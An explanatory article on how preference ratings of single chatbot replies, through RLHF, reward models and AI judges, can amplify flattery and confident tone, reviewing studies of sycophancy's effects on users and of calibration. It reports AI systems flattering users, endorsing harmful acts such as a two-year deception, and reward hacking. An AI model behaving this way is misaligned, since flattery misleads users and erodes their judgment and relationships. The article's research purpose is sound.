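# Chatbot reply features that win one-off preference ratings but may not serve users in the long run

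## How ratings of single replies shape a chatbot

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by predicting one word, or fragment of a word, after another. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it language. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to behave as an assistant. Much of post-training relies on preference ratings, in which a person or another AI model reads replies to the same prompt and records which is better, or gives each a score. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train the assistant to produce replies that score highly with a model trained to predict the ratings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

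Raters usually judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. A rater who compares two laptop recommendations, for example, does not buy the laptops. A reply can therefore win because it is polished, confident or long, whether or not it helps the person who follows its advice. How much this matters depends on how strongly training turns raters' preferences into chatbot behavior, and even a small preference can have a large effect.

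### From two replies to a trained assistant

Suppose a user asks which laptop to buy for editing video on a $1,000 budget. The model, which has already learned from example dialogues to answer like an assistant, generates two replies. Reply A names one Windows machine and gives three short reasons for it. Reply B asks which editing program the user works with before recommending anything. A rater picks A, and developers store the pair with A as the "chosen" reply and B as the "rejected" one. The rater may be a human or an AI annotator, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course based on the textbook, and the stored pair looks the same either way.

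Much information is lost at this step. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a reply on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the mark to "chosen" or "rejected" before training. In longer conversations, developers normally collect a rating only on the final reply. "Chosen" means only that the reply was rated better than the alternative on the screen, so both replies may be wrong, as Lambert points out. The stored pair also doesn't include the reason for the choice. A reply may have won because it was clear, because it sounded confident, or because the rater was in a hurry.

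From many thousands of such pairs developers train a reward model, usually a language model with a small added component that outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

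Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is about 0.1 if the model gave the chosen reply a 90% chance and about 1.6 if it gave it 20%. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation of human preferences. It is only an approximation because people's preferences shift during labeling, depend on how the comparison is framed, and are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), which a single score per reply cannot represent.

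Developers can use the ratings in several ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the assistant's parameters to favor higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the stored pairs, raising the probability of each chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Under ideal conditions, it reaches the same result as maximizing reward with that penalty. Best-of-N sampling draws N replies to a prompt, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. This leaves the assistant unchanged, though developers can also use the top replies as new training examples. Leaving out the reward model does not protect against flaws in the ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference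 Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites work by Rafailov and colleagues in which direct methods over-optimized an imperfect signal in much the same way as methods with an explicit reward model.

Language models are increasingly replacing people as raters. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000 and describes a typical delivery period of six weeks, with part of the early batches going to waste. Many teams instead give the two replies and some criteria to a language model, called an AI judge, and record its pick. The makers of the latest assistants have not disclosed how much they rely on AI judges and how much on people.

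### How a slight tilt grows

Suppose raters have a mild preference for some feature, such as a cheerful opening line, and choose the reply that has it in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will score a reply with the feature ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, higher than an otherwise equal reply without it.

Training then seeks the highest average score, minus a penalty. The penalty is a number β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for replies have moved from those of the starting model. A small β makes movement cheap. For a given prompt, write π₀(y) for the starting probability of reply y and π(y) for its probability after training. The quantity to maximize is

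Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Setting the derivative for each reply to zero yields r(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0, where λ is a constant that keeps the total at one. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

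So the ideal end point is the starting model with every reply reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. This amplifies the preference for a feature. With β = 0.1, a score advantage of 0.405 multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(0.405/0.1), which is approximately 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model used the cheerful opening in 10% of replies, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 6.4 to 1, so the opening appears in about 86% of replies.

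The result is very sensitive to β, as the same calculation shows for other values and for a still weaker preference:

| β | Share of replies with the feature if raters prefer it 53% of the time | Share if raters prefer it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 99.7% |

The 53% column corresponds to an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who are concerned that stress may sway raters. If a fifth of ratings come from people whose stress shifts their choices by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves only from 50% to 53%, a score gap of about 0.12. Collecting more ratings tends to cancel out independent errors around a fair judgment, but it does not remove a lean in one direction. Their paper offers a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and the size of the effect in real systems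 has not been measured.

Low values of β magnify the effect of differences in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that at a β of 0.001 the ideal model has in effect only one answer left. Higher scores may also stop corresponding to better replies. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize, the learned score kept rising after the score from a larger "gold" reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, had begun to fall. Raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

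The 86% figure rests on assumptions that no real training run meets. It assumes that the feature is independent of everything else the reward model scores and adds the same 0.405 to any reply, that the reward model has learned the 60% preference exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. PPO only approximates that optimum, and only when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The figure also depends on the method. If 16 replies differed only in the cheerful opening, best-of-16 sampling would return one with the opening whenever at least one of them had it, about 81% of the time, and a smaller score gap would give the same result. Real replies differ in many other ways, so a bonus of 0.405 changes which one is chosen only when their other scores are close. The 86% mainly illustrates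 how steep the exponential is and is of little use as a forecast.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Shapira and colleagues derive a more general condition that doesn't require it. At the ideal optimum, a feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential weight among the starting model's replies. (Their β is the inverse of the penalty used here, so their β of 10 is the 0.1 above.) Under light training pressure, this reduces to whether replies with the feature score higher on average. Under heavy pressure, a few replies with extremely high scores can make up most of the total weight and reverse the direction of the change. Their experiments support the simpler condition. They split prompts containing a user's mistake by whether the reward model, on average, scored agreement above correction. As N grew, best-of-N sampling produced more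 agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less on the rest.

A feature can therefore spread even if no rater cares about it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model (half a billion parameters) on multiple-choice arithmetic, with someone's suggested answer included in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right across training runs, from 10% to 90%, then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Wrong suggestions had almost no influence on models trained with 10% or 25% accuracy, or with no suggestions. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so the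 model learned to defer only where doing so increased its reward.

The effect sizes from a half-billion-parameter model doing sums will not carry over to a commercial assistant, but the logic probably will. If a model's longer replies tend to be more accurate, training it on ratings that reward only accuracy will still lengthen its replies. An increase in a feature after training is therefore weak evidence that raters liked it. Better evidence comes from pairs of replies that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature.

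### A reply, a conversation, a laptop

Reply A won on single-turn feedback, a rating of one reply given before the conversation continues or the user acts on it. Suppose the user then mentions that all their projects are in Final Cut Pro, which runs only on Apple devices. The Windows machine in reply A can't run it, so the exchange has to start over. Reply B looked unhelpful on its own, but it would have led the user to say this in their next message. Multi-turn feedback, a rating or reward that depends on how the rest of the conversation goes, could rank B above A.

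A conversation can also end well but lead to a bad purchase. The user might thank the assistant, buy the Apple laptop it recommended, and find three weeks later that two projects have filled its storage. Outcome-based feedback is a rating or measurement made after the user has acted on the reply and has seen, or been shown, the result. When researchers ask the same user twice, the first score is the immediate rating and the second is the hindsight rating. This contrast corresponds to the formal distinction between foresight value and hindsight value.

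Later feedback is slower and costs more, and it can also mislead. A faulty battery will lower the rating of good advice. The user who overpaid by $200 may never learn of the cheaper machine, and so may still give the advice full marks. Feedback from real customers does not necessarily reflect outcomes either. People mostly click thumbs-up before they have bought anything, and such clicks went into the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for its flattery.

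### What counts as serving the user

Long-run welfare means how the user's tasks, knowledge, relationships and well-being fare after the conversation. This definition doesn't settle what to count. One option is to count whether the person is content, less worried or less lonely. Another is to count what the user would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. A more practical option is to count measurable results, such as money spent, errors made, or marks on a test taken without the assistant.

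A laptop buyer who is delighted with an overpriced machine does well by the first standard and badly by the third. By the second, it depends on what the buyer would say after seeing the price elsewhere. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert cites two older arguments from economics that make the difficulty worse. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that what people choose is not the same as what they prefer, and Albert Hirschman added in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a writer may enjoy praise for a draft and also wish to be someone who wants criticism. If the writer picks the more flattering of two replies, the stored pair reflects the enjoyment of praise but not the wish to want criticism.

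No study measures every aspect of a user's welfare. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are a week later, test what they remember, or give them a loneliness questionnaire. A feature that doesn't lower test scores may still lose the user money or reduce their confidence, so a good result on one measure does not guarantee good results on the others.

For any given feature of replies, then, we need to know whether it wins ratings of single replies, how it affects users afterwards, and whether later feedback would reveal any harm. The answers vary independently. Clear writing presumably wins ratings and serves users too, so there would be nothing to correct. Another feature might harm users without their ever noticing, and that harm would show up only in a direct measurement, not even in ratings given in hindsight.

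It also matters whether a study's ratings came from people or from an AI judge. An AI judge has biases from its training and from the criteria in its prompt, and these may not match people's biases. A feature can score well with AI judges while human readers are indifferent to it or find it tiresome, and the reverse can also happen. An experiment with AI judges is relevant to assistants that learned from AI judges, but an experiment with people is needed to show whether people share those preferences. Since developers do not disclose how much they use each kind of rating, evidence about either kind leaves some doubt about what shaped a particular assistant.

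## Agreement and flattery

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with, validates or praises the user more than the facts warrant. The simplest case is agreeing with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, describe a broader kind, social sycophancy, in which the chatbot approves of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. This is harder to detect because there is nowhere to look up, for example, who was wrong in a quarrel between flatmates. A reply can also be socially sycophantic while contradicting the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with them but still flatters them.

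### How a taste for agreement gets into training

Evidence that raters like agreement goes back at least to 2023, when *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al.) examined what predicts people's choices between replies. Replies that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, but the result was about raters, whose liking for agreement presumably hasn't changed much.

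Shapira and colleagues, who cite this result, offer two explanations. A rater may pick the more supportive reply out of tact, without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and take the correction for an error. If the second explanation matters, ratings should be most skewed when people judge replies to their own prompts, as ordinary users do when they click thumbs-up, because the rater then holds any mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

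A lean among raters doesn't guarantee a more sycophantic chatbot. Suppose a prompt contains a mistaken belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that endorse the mistake, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing and the correcting replies. Ideal training then changes the share of endorsing replies by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀]

So endorsement spreads when m₁ exceeds m₀, which is the earlier correlation condition applied to agreement. The size of the change also depends on p. If β is 0.1, every endorsing reply scores 0.2 and every correcting reply scores 0, then m₁ is about 7.4 times m₀. A model that endorsed the mistake in 20% of its replies then ends up endorsing it in 65%, while a model that endorsed it in only 0.1% ends up at 0.7%. A model that knows the facts firmly is therefore quite well protected, even when the reward favors agreement.

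The gap in scores can arise only from pairs in which one reply endorses the mistake and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices, the sign of the gap depends on the raters' average log-odds of picking the endorsing reply in these pairs. The average reflects how strongly raters prefer one reply in each pair, as well as how many pairs favor it. If raters pick the endorsing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative (0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 ≈ −0.04), so the correcting replies score higher on average even though raters favor the endorsing reply in most pairs.

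The same researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong answer or objection, and generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the share was slightly higher when the user had challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?" Correction scored higher on most prompts, but these questions had known answers, so a reward model had some chance of detecting the mistake. It has much less information to judge by when the user describes a personal conflict, such as a fight with a sister.

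Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the notation used here, the penalty is β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example it is 0.1 × ln 7.4, or 0.2, which cancels the advantage and returns the share of endorsing replies to 20%. The penalty yields the model closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all models that endorse the mistake no more often than the starting model did. It prevents training from raising the share above the original 20% but does not lower it.

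Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically and did not train a model with it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. In practice, a person or program must recognize agreement, which is difficult because a reply can endorse a view by omission. A model trained hard against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors, which is another form of reward hacking. The method also requires knowing that the user's belief is false. Nobody can supply that label for most personal disputes, where the model has only one side's account.

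### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human judgments on 11,587 prompts. Of these, 3,027 were general requests for advice. Another 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who behaved badly; the researchers used only posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong. The remaining 6,560 described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

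On general advice questions, people endorsed the advice-seeker's action 39% of the time. The paper describes the models' rate as 48% higher, which is easy to misread as a relative increase. The Decoder gives the differences in the paper's chart as percentage points, from 38 above the human rate for the lowest model to 55 for the highest, which puts the average model near 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or clearly didn't. The typical model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so most of its replies took no explicit side. Cheng and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in October 2025, and the models they tested, including GPT-4o, are from an earlier generation than today's.

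The researchers tested how this approval affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, filing their analysis plan before collecting the data. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit voters had blamed the writer of each post, while GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read a reply that either approved of their behavior or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The approving model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did without special instructions.

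| Effect of approving replies, in points on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

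Repair here means apologizing, taking the first step to improve matters, or changing one's own behavior. Participants stated their willingness to do this, which is only an intention, minutes after reading or chatting. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person, which provided a limited measure of behavior. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

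In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict knew who was to blame, and some participants may have been right to feel innocent. But the researchers assigned people to the two models at random, so the quarrels in the two groups should have been similar on average. The extra point of confidence came from the chatbot's attitude, not the quarrels themselves.

Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the approving model 6 to 9% more on scales of competence and integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. The live-chat participants gave these ratings after eight turns, so rating the whole conversation had the same flaw as rating a single reply.

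The approval is also hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. A model answered that the deception, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use measured, academic-sounding language like this. Some participants called the approving models objective or fair. In the second experiment, those who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly swayed by its approval. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports three other experiments in which participants likewise considered agreeing chatbots unbiased and disagreeing ones highly biased.

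Telling participants that the advice came from an AI didn't reduce its influence either, though they trusted it less than identical advice with a human label.

The weak point in these experiments is that they compared approving replies only with disapproving ones. They had no neutral group because participants tended to read replies meant to be neutral as mild approval. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite, and some of the gap in quality ratings may come from people resenting the criticism.

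### Twelve conversations in three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral comparison and followed people for longer. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 adults in the United States, using a late-2024 release of GPT-4o under different instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking sides. Its replies still tended to include approval, so a second pass removed it. A challenging version, used in the last two studies, questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

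The first study asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want with a personal problem. They valued understanding and reassurance far more from someone close to them than from an AI system, but valued practical advice about equally from either. Another 391 people then talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral version about a problem. They rated the sycophantic version higher for understanding, reassurance and giving them certainty, but no higher for information. Its advantage was therefore mostly in the kinds of support people look for from friends and family.

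In the third study, 592 people had one such conversation and then imagined discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

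In the three-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to one of the three chatbot versions or to no chatbot. About 84% of those with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, each 7 to 20 turns long. The topics were possibly unwise plans or habits, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions.

Participants rated each conversation. Throughout the trial, people with the sycophantic version felt more understood than those with either alternative. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more willing to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, and grew faster with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The preference for the sycophantic version did not reverse over repeated ratings, so training on the twelfth rating would have favored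 the same behavior as training on the first.

The researchers found a downside only when they asked about life outside the chat. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. People in the sycophantic group also became more willing to take personal problems to their chatbot, and their preference for close friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

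The researchers registered the satisfaction measure in advance, but as an exploratory one. The result compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group. People without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys, so it doesn't show that the sycophantic version left anyone less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot. The proposed explanation is that people compare how well the chatbot understands them with how well other people do. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, while the difference in the sycophantic group was only 0.13. Statistically, this narrowing accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the causation could partly run the other way, if people who had grown dissatisfied with their friends came to appreciate the chatbot more.

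Several other plausible harms did not appear. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic version had no significant effect on intellectual humility (d = 0.01), how well participants felt other people understood them (d = −0.08) or how much time they spent with others (d = −0.03). General mood did not differ between the three versions. Participants also did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person (d = 0.06), although agreeing chatbots did inflate such self-ratings in the experiments Hedrih describes.

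An additional experiment with 1,099 people tested whether the sycophantic version makes users blame the other party in a conflict. After one conversation, it had neither increased blame nor reduced perspective-taking relative to the neutral version. This partly conflicts with the large effects that Cheng and colleagues found, although both results can hold because feeling in the right isn't quite the same as blaming someone else. The null result strengthens the suspicion that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving replies, and that approval does less harm when the alternative is a neutral answer.

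### What people choose and what they say they want

In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, another 500 participants had a three-turn conversation with each of the three versions, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often praised its objectivity. None of these participants had been through the three-week trial, so the study doesn't show what people would choose after long experience of all three versions. It does suggest that letting users choose a chatbot's personality won't do much about sycophancy, because many would choose the sycophantic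 one.

Which chatbot people rate higher can depend on what they are asked. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. In it, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that affirmed their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model in its default state. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who got the challenging one said they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. The default model had about the same effects on liking, enjoyment and effort as the affirming one.

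Hall and Hart's participants reported how much they felt they had learned, which is not the same as passing a test. Even so, the result qualifies the lesson of the three-week trial, because it suggests that researchers may not need to wait weeks, or ask about users' friendships, to get a measure that doesn't simply favor agreement. When participants were asked about learning at the end of the same conversation, the answers favored less agreement. The question has to be specific, though. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked how helpful each conversation was, participants still rated the sycophantic version higher.

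People also say they want things that they don't choose in practice. *Designed to Agree*, an article on chatbots and social cohesion, cites a survey whose respondents said they wanted more challenge and correction from AI. This fits Hirschman's point about preferences over preferences. Making a chatbot less agreeable may be relatively easy. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies that played along with delusions by 73.8%. However, it is unclear whether people would leave such a setting on.

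Feedback based on outcomes might do better than any of these ratings, but the outcomes of personal advice are hard to judge. A user who never apologizes to a friend doesn't find out how the apology would have gone. If the friendship then fades, the user can easily conclude that the chatbot was right about the friend.

### When validation is what a person needs

Raters who reward validation may be recognizing something of real value. A grieving person rarely needs a counterargument, and someone bullied at work may badly need to hear that the bullying was wrong. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepts that training on users' preferences predictably leads to sycophancy, but questions how the evidence should be read. Meng points out that humans flatter one another too, and warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less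 appealing to use (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

The first point concerns the baseline. Cheng and colleagues had compared chatbots with strangers on the internet, who lose nothing by being blunt. In their response to Meng, they defend this choice by arguing that users often treat chatbots as neutral outsiders, and they report that the results also held against the judgments of online crowdworkers. They leave open whether close friends would side with the user more or less than strangers do. Friends may be kinder, but they also have to live with the consequences of bad advice. The dispute affects how excessive the chatbots' approval looks beside human advice, but not the experiments, which compared one kind of reply with another.

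The worry about empathy is harder to answer. Both groups of researchers deliberately chose situations in which validation was risky. Cheng and colleagues took their imagined conflicts from people whom voters had blamed, and Ibrahim and colleagues built their topics around questionable plans. Their results therefore reveal little about users who are in the right, and agreeing with those users isn't sycophancy. This makes training difficult because a rater usually can't tell sycophancy from deserved agreement. The rater sees only one person's account of a conflict and a supportive reply, which reads equally well whether or not the account is fair.

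A chatbot may be able to comfort people without endorsing what they did. It could say "That sounds like a horrible evening," which recognizes a feeling, rather than "you were right to walk out," which approves an action. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content and found that a warm, informal style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a chatbot can be friendly without pushing people toward self-justification. But a friendly tone is not the same as emotional validation, and in their response to Meng the researchers agree that the role of validation still has to be separated out.

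The three-week trial doesn't separate sympathy from approval either. To make their neutral version, Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating and affirming language in general, which may well have included sympathy for the user's feelings as well as approval of the user's plans. The lower social satisfaction in the sycophantic group could be due to the sympathy, the approval or both. If sympathy is responsible, an honest chatbot that is very good at making people feel understood might have the same effect.

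People in the trial felt better after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the others, which is a gain if contentment counts as part of welfare. But the researchers detected no cumulative benefit over three weeks. In earlier research on human relationships, feeling understood was associated with greater intellectual humility and other lasting benefits, but none of those they measured appeared in this trial. The trial studied a broad sample of adults discussing everyday dilemmas, so it can't rule out that an evening of unconditional support would help someone in acute distress, or that it would seriously harm someone with a delusion. An experiment could settle more of this by independently varying whether the user is in the right, whether the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings, and whether it endorses what the user did.

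## Confident tone

A rater who reads only one person's account of a quarrel cannot check it. Factual answers are easier to check in principle, but looking them up takes time. Raters may therefore use how confident a reply sounds as a quick guide to whether it is right.

A confident tone helps users judge an answer only if confidence tracks accuracy, and it may not. An assistant that is right half the time can sound more certain than one that is right 90% of the time. To know which answers to check, users need an assistant's confidence to rise and fall with its chance of being right, which is called calibration.

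### Calibration in numbers

An assistant is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose it answers 100 questions. It claims to be 90% sure of 60 answers, and 42 of them (70%) are right. It claims to be 60% sure of the other 40, and 24 of them (60%) are right. It is well calibrated on the second group and 20 points overconfident on the first. The standard summary, expected calibration error, averages such gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, write it in a form equivalent to

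ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracy in group k − average confidence in group k|

where nₖ of the N answers fall in group k. Here it comes to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 points.

This assistant got 66 of 100 answers right. If another assistant also got 66 right and said "I'm 66% sure" every time, its calibration error would be zero, but its users couldn't tell which 34 answers to distrust. An assistant therefore needs both a low calibration error and confidence that differs between right and wrong answers.

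Chatbots seldom give their confidence as a percentage. They hedge ("I think", "I'm not certain, but"), express certainty ("definitely", "I'm confident that"), or state the claim without either.

### What human raters reward

The clearest experiment on human raters is *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), though the models it used are now long out of date. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, to answer with authority, or to use simple or complex language. Paid crowdworkers then marked the replies for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 replies themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

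| Hidden instruction on tone | Replies with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. The researchers' figures are probably based on 60 or fewer replies per style, so the researchers' ranking could be partly due to chance. But the crowdworkers missed too many errors in the authoritative replies for chance to be a likely explanation. Cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which helps explain their lower true error rate.

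A separate group of raters scored overall quality and rated the cautious replies worst. Across all the replies, assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated (0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since better replies may also sound more assured. The cautious replies' low scores were also partly fair, because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

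In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty and doubt. Both were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72% for certainty, 5.02% against 4.47% for doubt). In direct comparisons, raters picked plain statements about 9% more often than statements expressing either.

A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, paired with the openings of possible replies, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to choosing the plain one more than 99% of the time. The openings contained no answers, so these scores are weak evidence about full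 replies, but they suggest that a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into a heavy penalty for hedging.

Raters may have been partly right to prefer confident answers. When the same researchers had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were correct 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time. A rater who rejects hedged replies will therefore reject more wrong ones. To test whether hedging itself lowers ratings, researchers have to add a hedge to an answer and leave the rest of the answer unchanged.

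*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the effect of tone, mostly on AI judges but also in a small human study. Nine people judged 100 answers, each seeing a plain, hedged or certain version alongside the correct answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and certain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, so tone had practically no influence on people who could see whether an answer was right. Hosking's crowdworkers had to check the answers themselves, and many evidently didn't do so.

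### AI judges and hedged answers

The AI judges in the same study also had the correct answer, and most still marked hedged answers down. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was hardly affected. In another test, a larger Llama 3 model compared replies from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's replies in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's replies.

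Those judges are from an earlier generation, but later studies found the same preference. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), every language model tested scored confident answers to job-interview questions higher than hedged ones, with averages of 3.276 and 2.610 respectively.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, took pairs of replies that people had already ranked and made the better reply less assertive and the worse one more assertive. They then measured what share of each judge's correct verdicts flipped. Strong general-purpose models flipped between 6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 12% (DeepSeek-R1) of their correct verdicts, while Prometheus, a small model fine-tuned for judging, flipped 68%. Among reward models, the two trained on the largest and cleanest data flipped 6 to 7%, and the rest flipped 19 to 28%.

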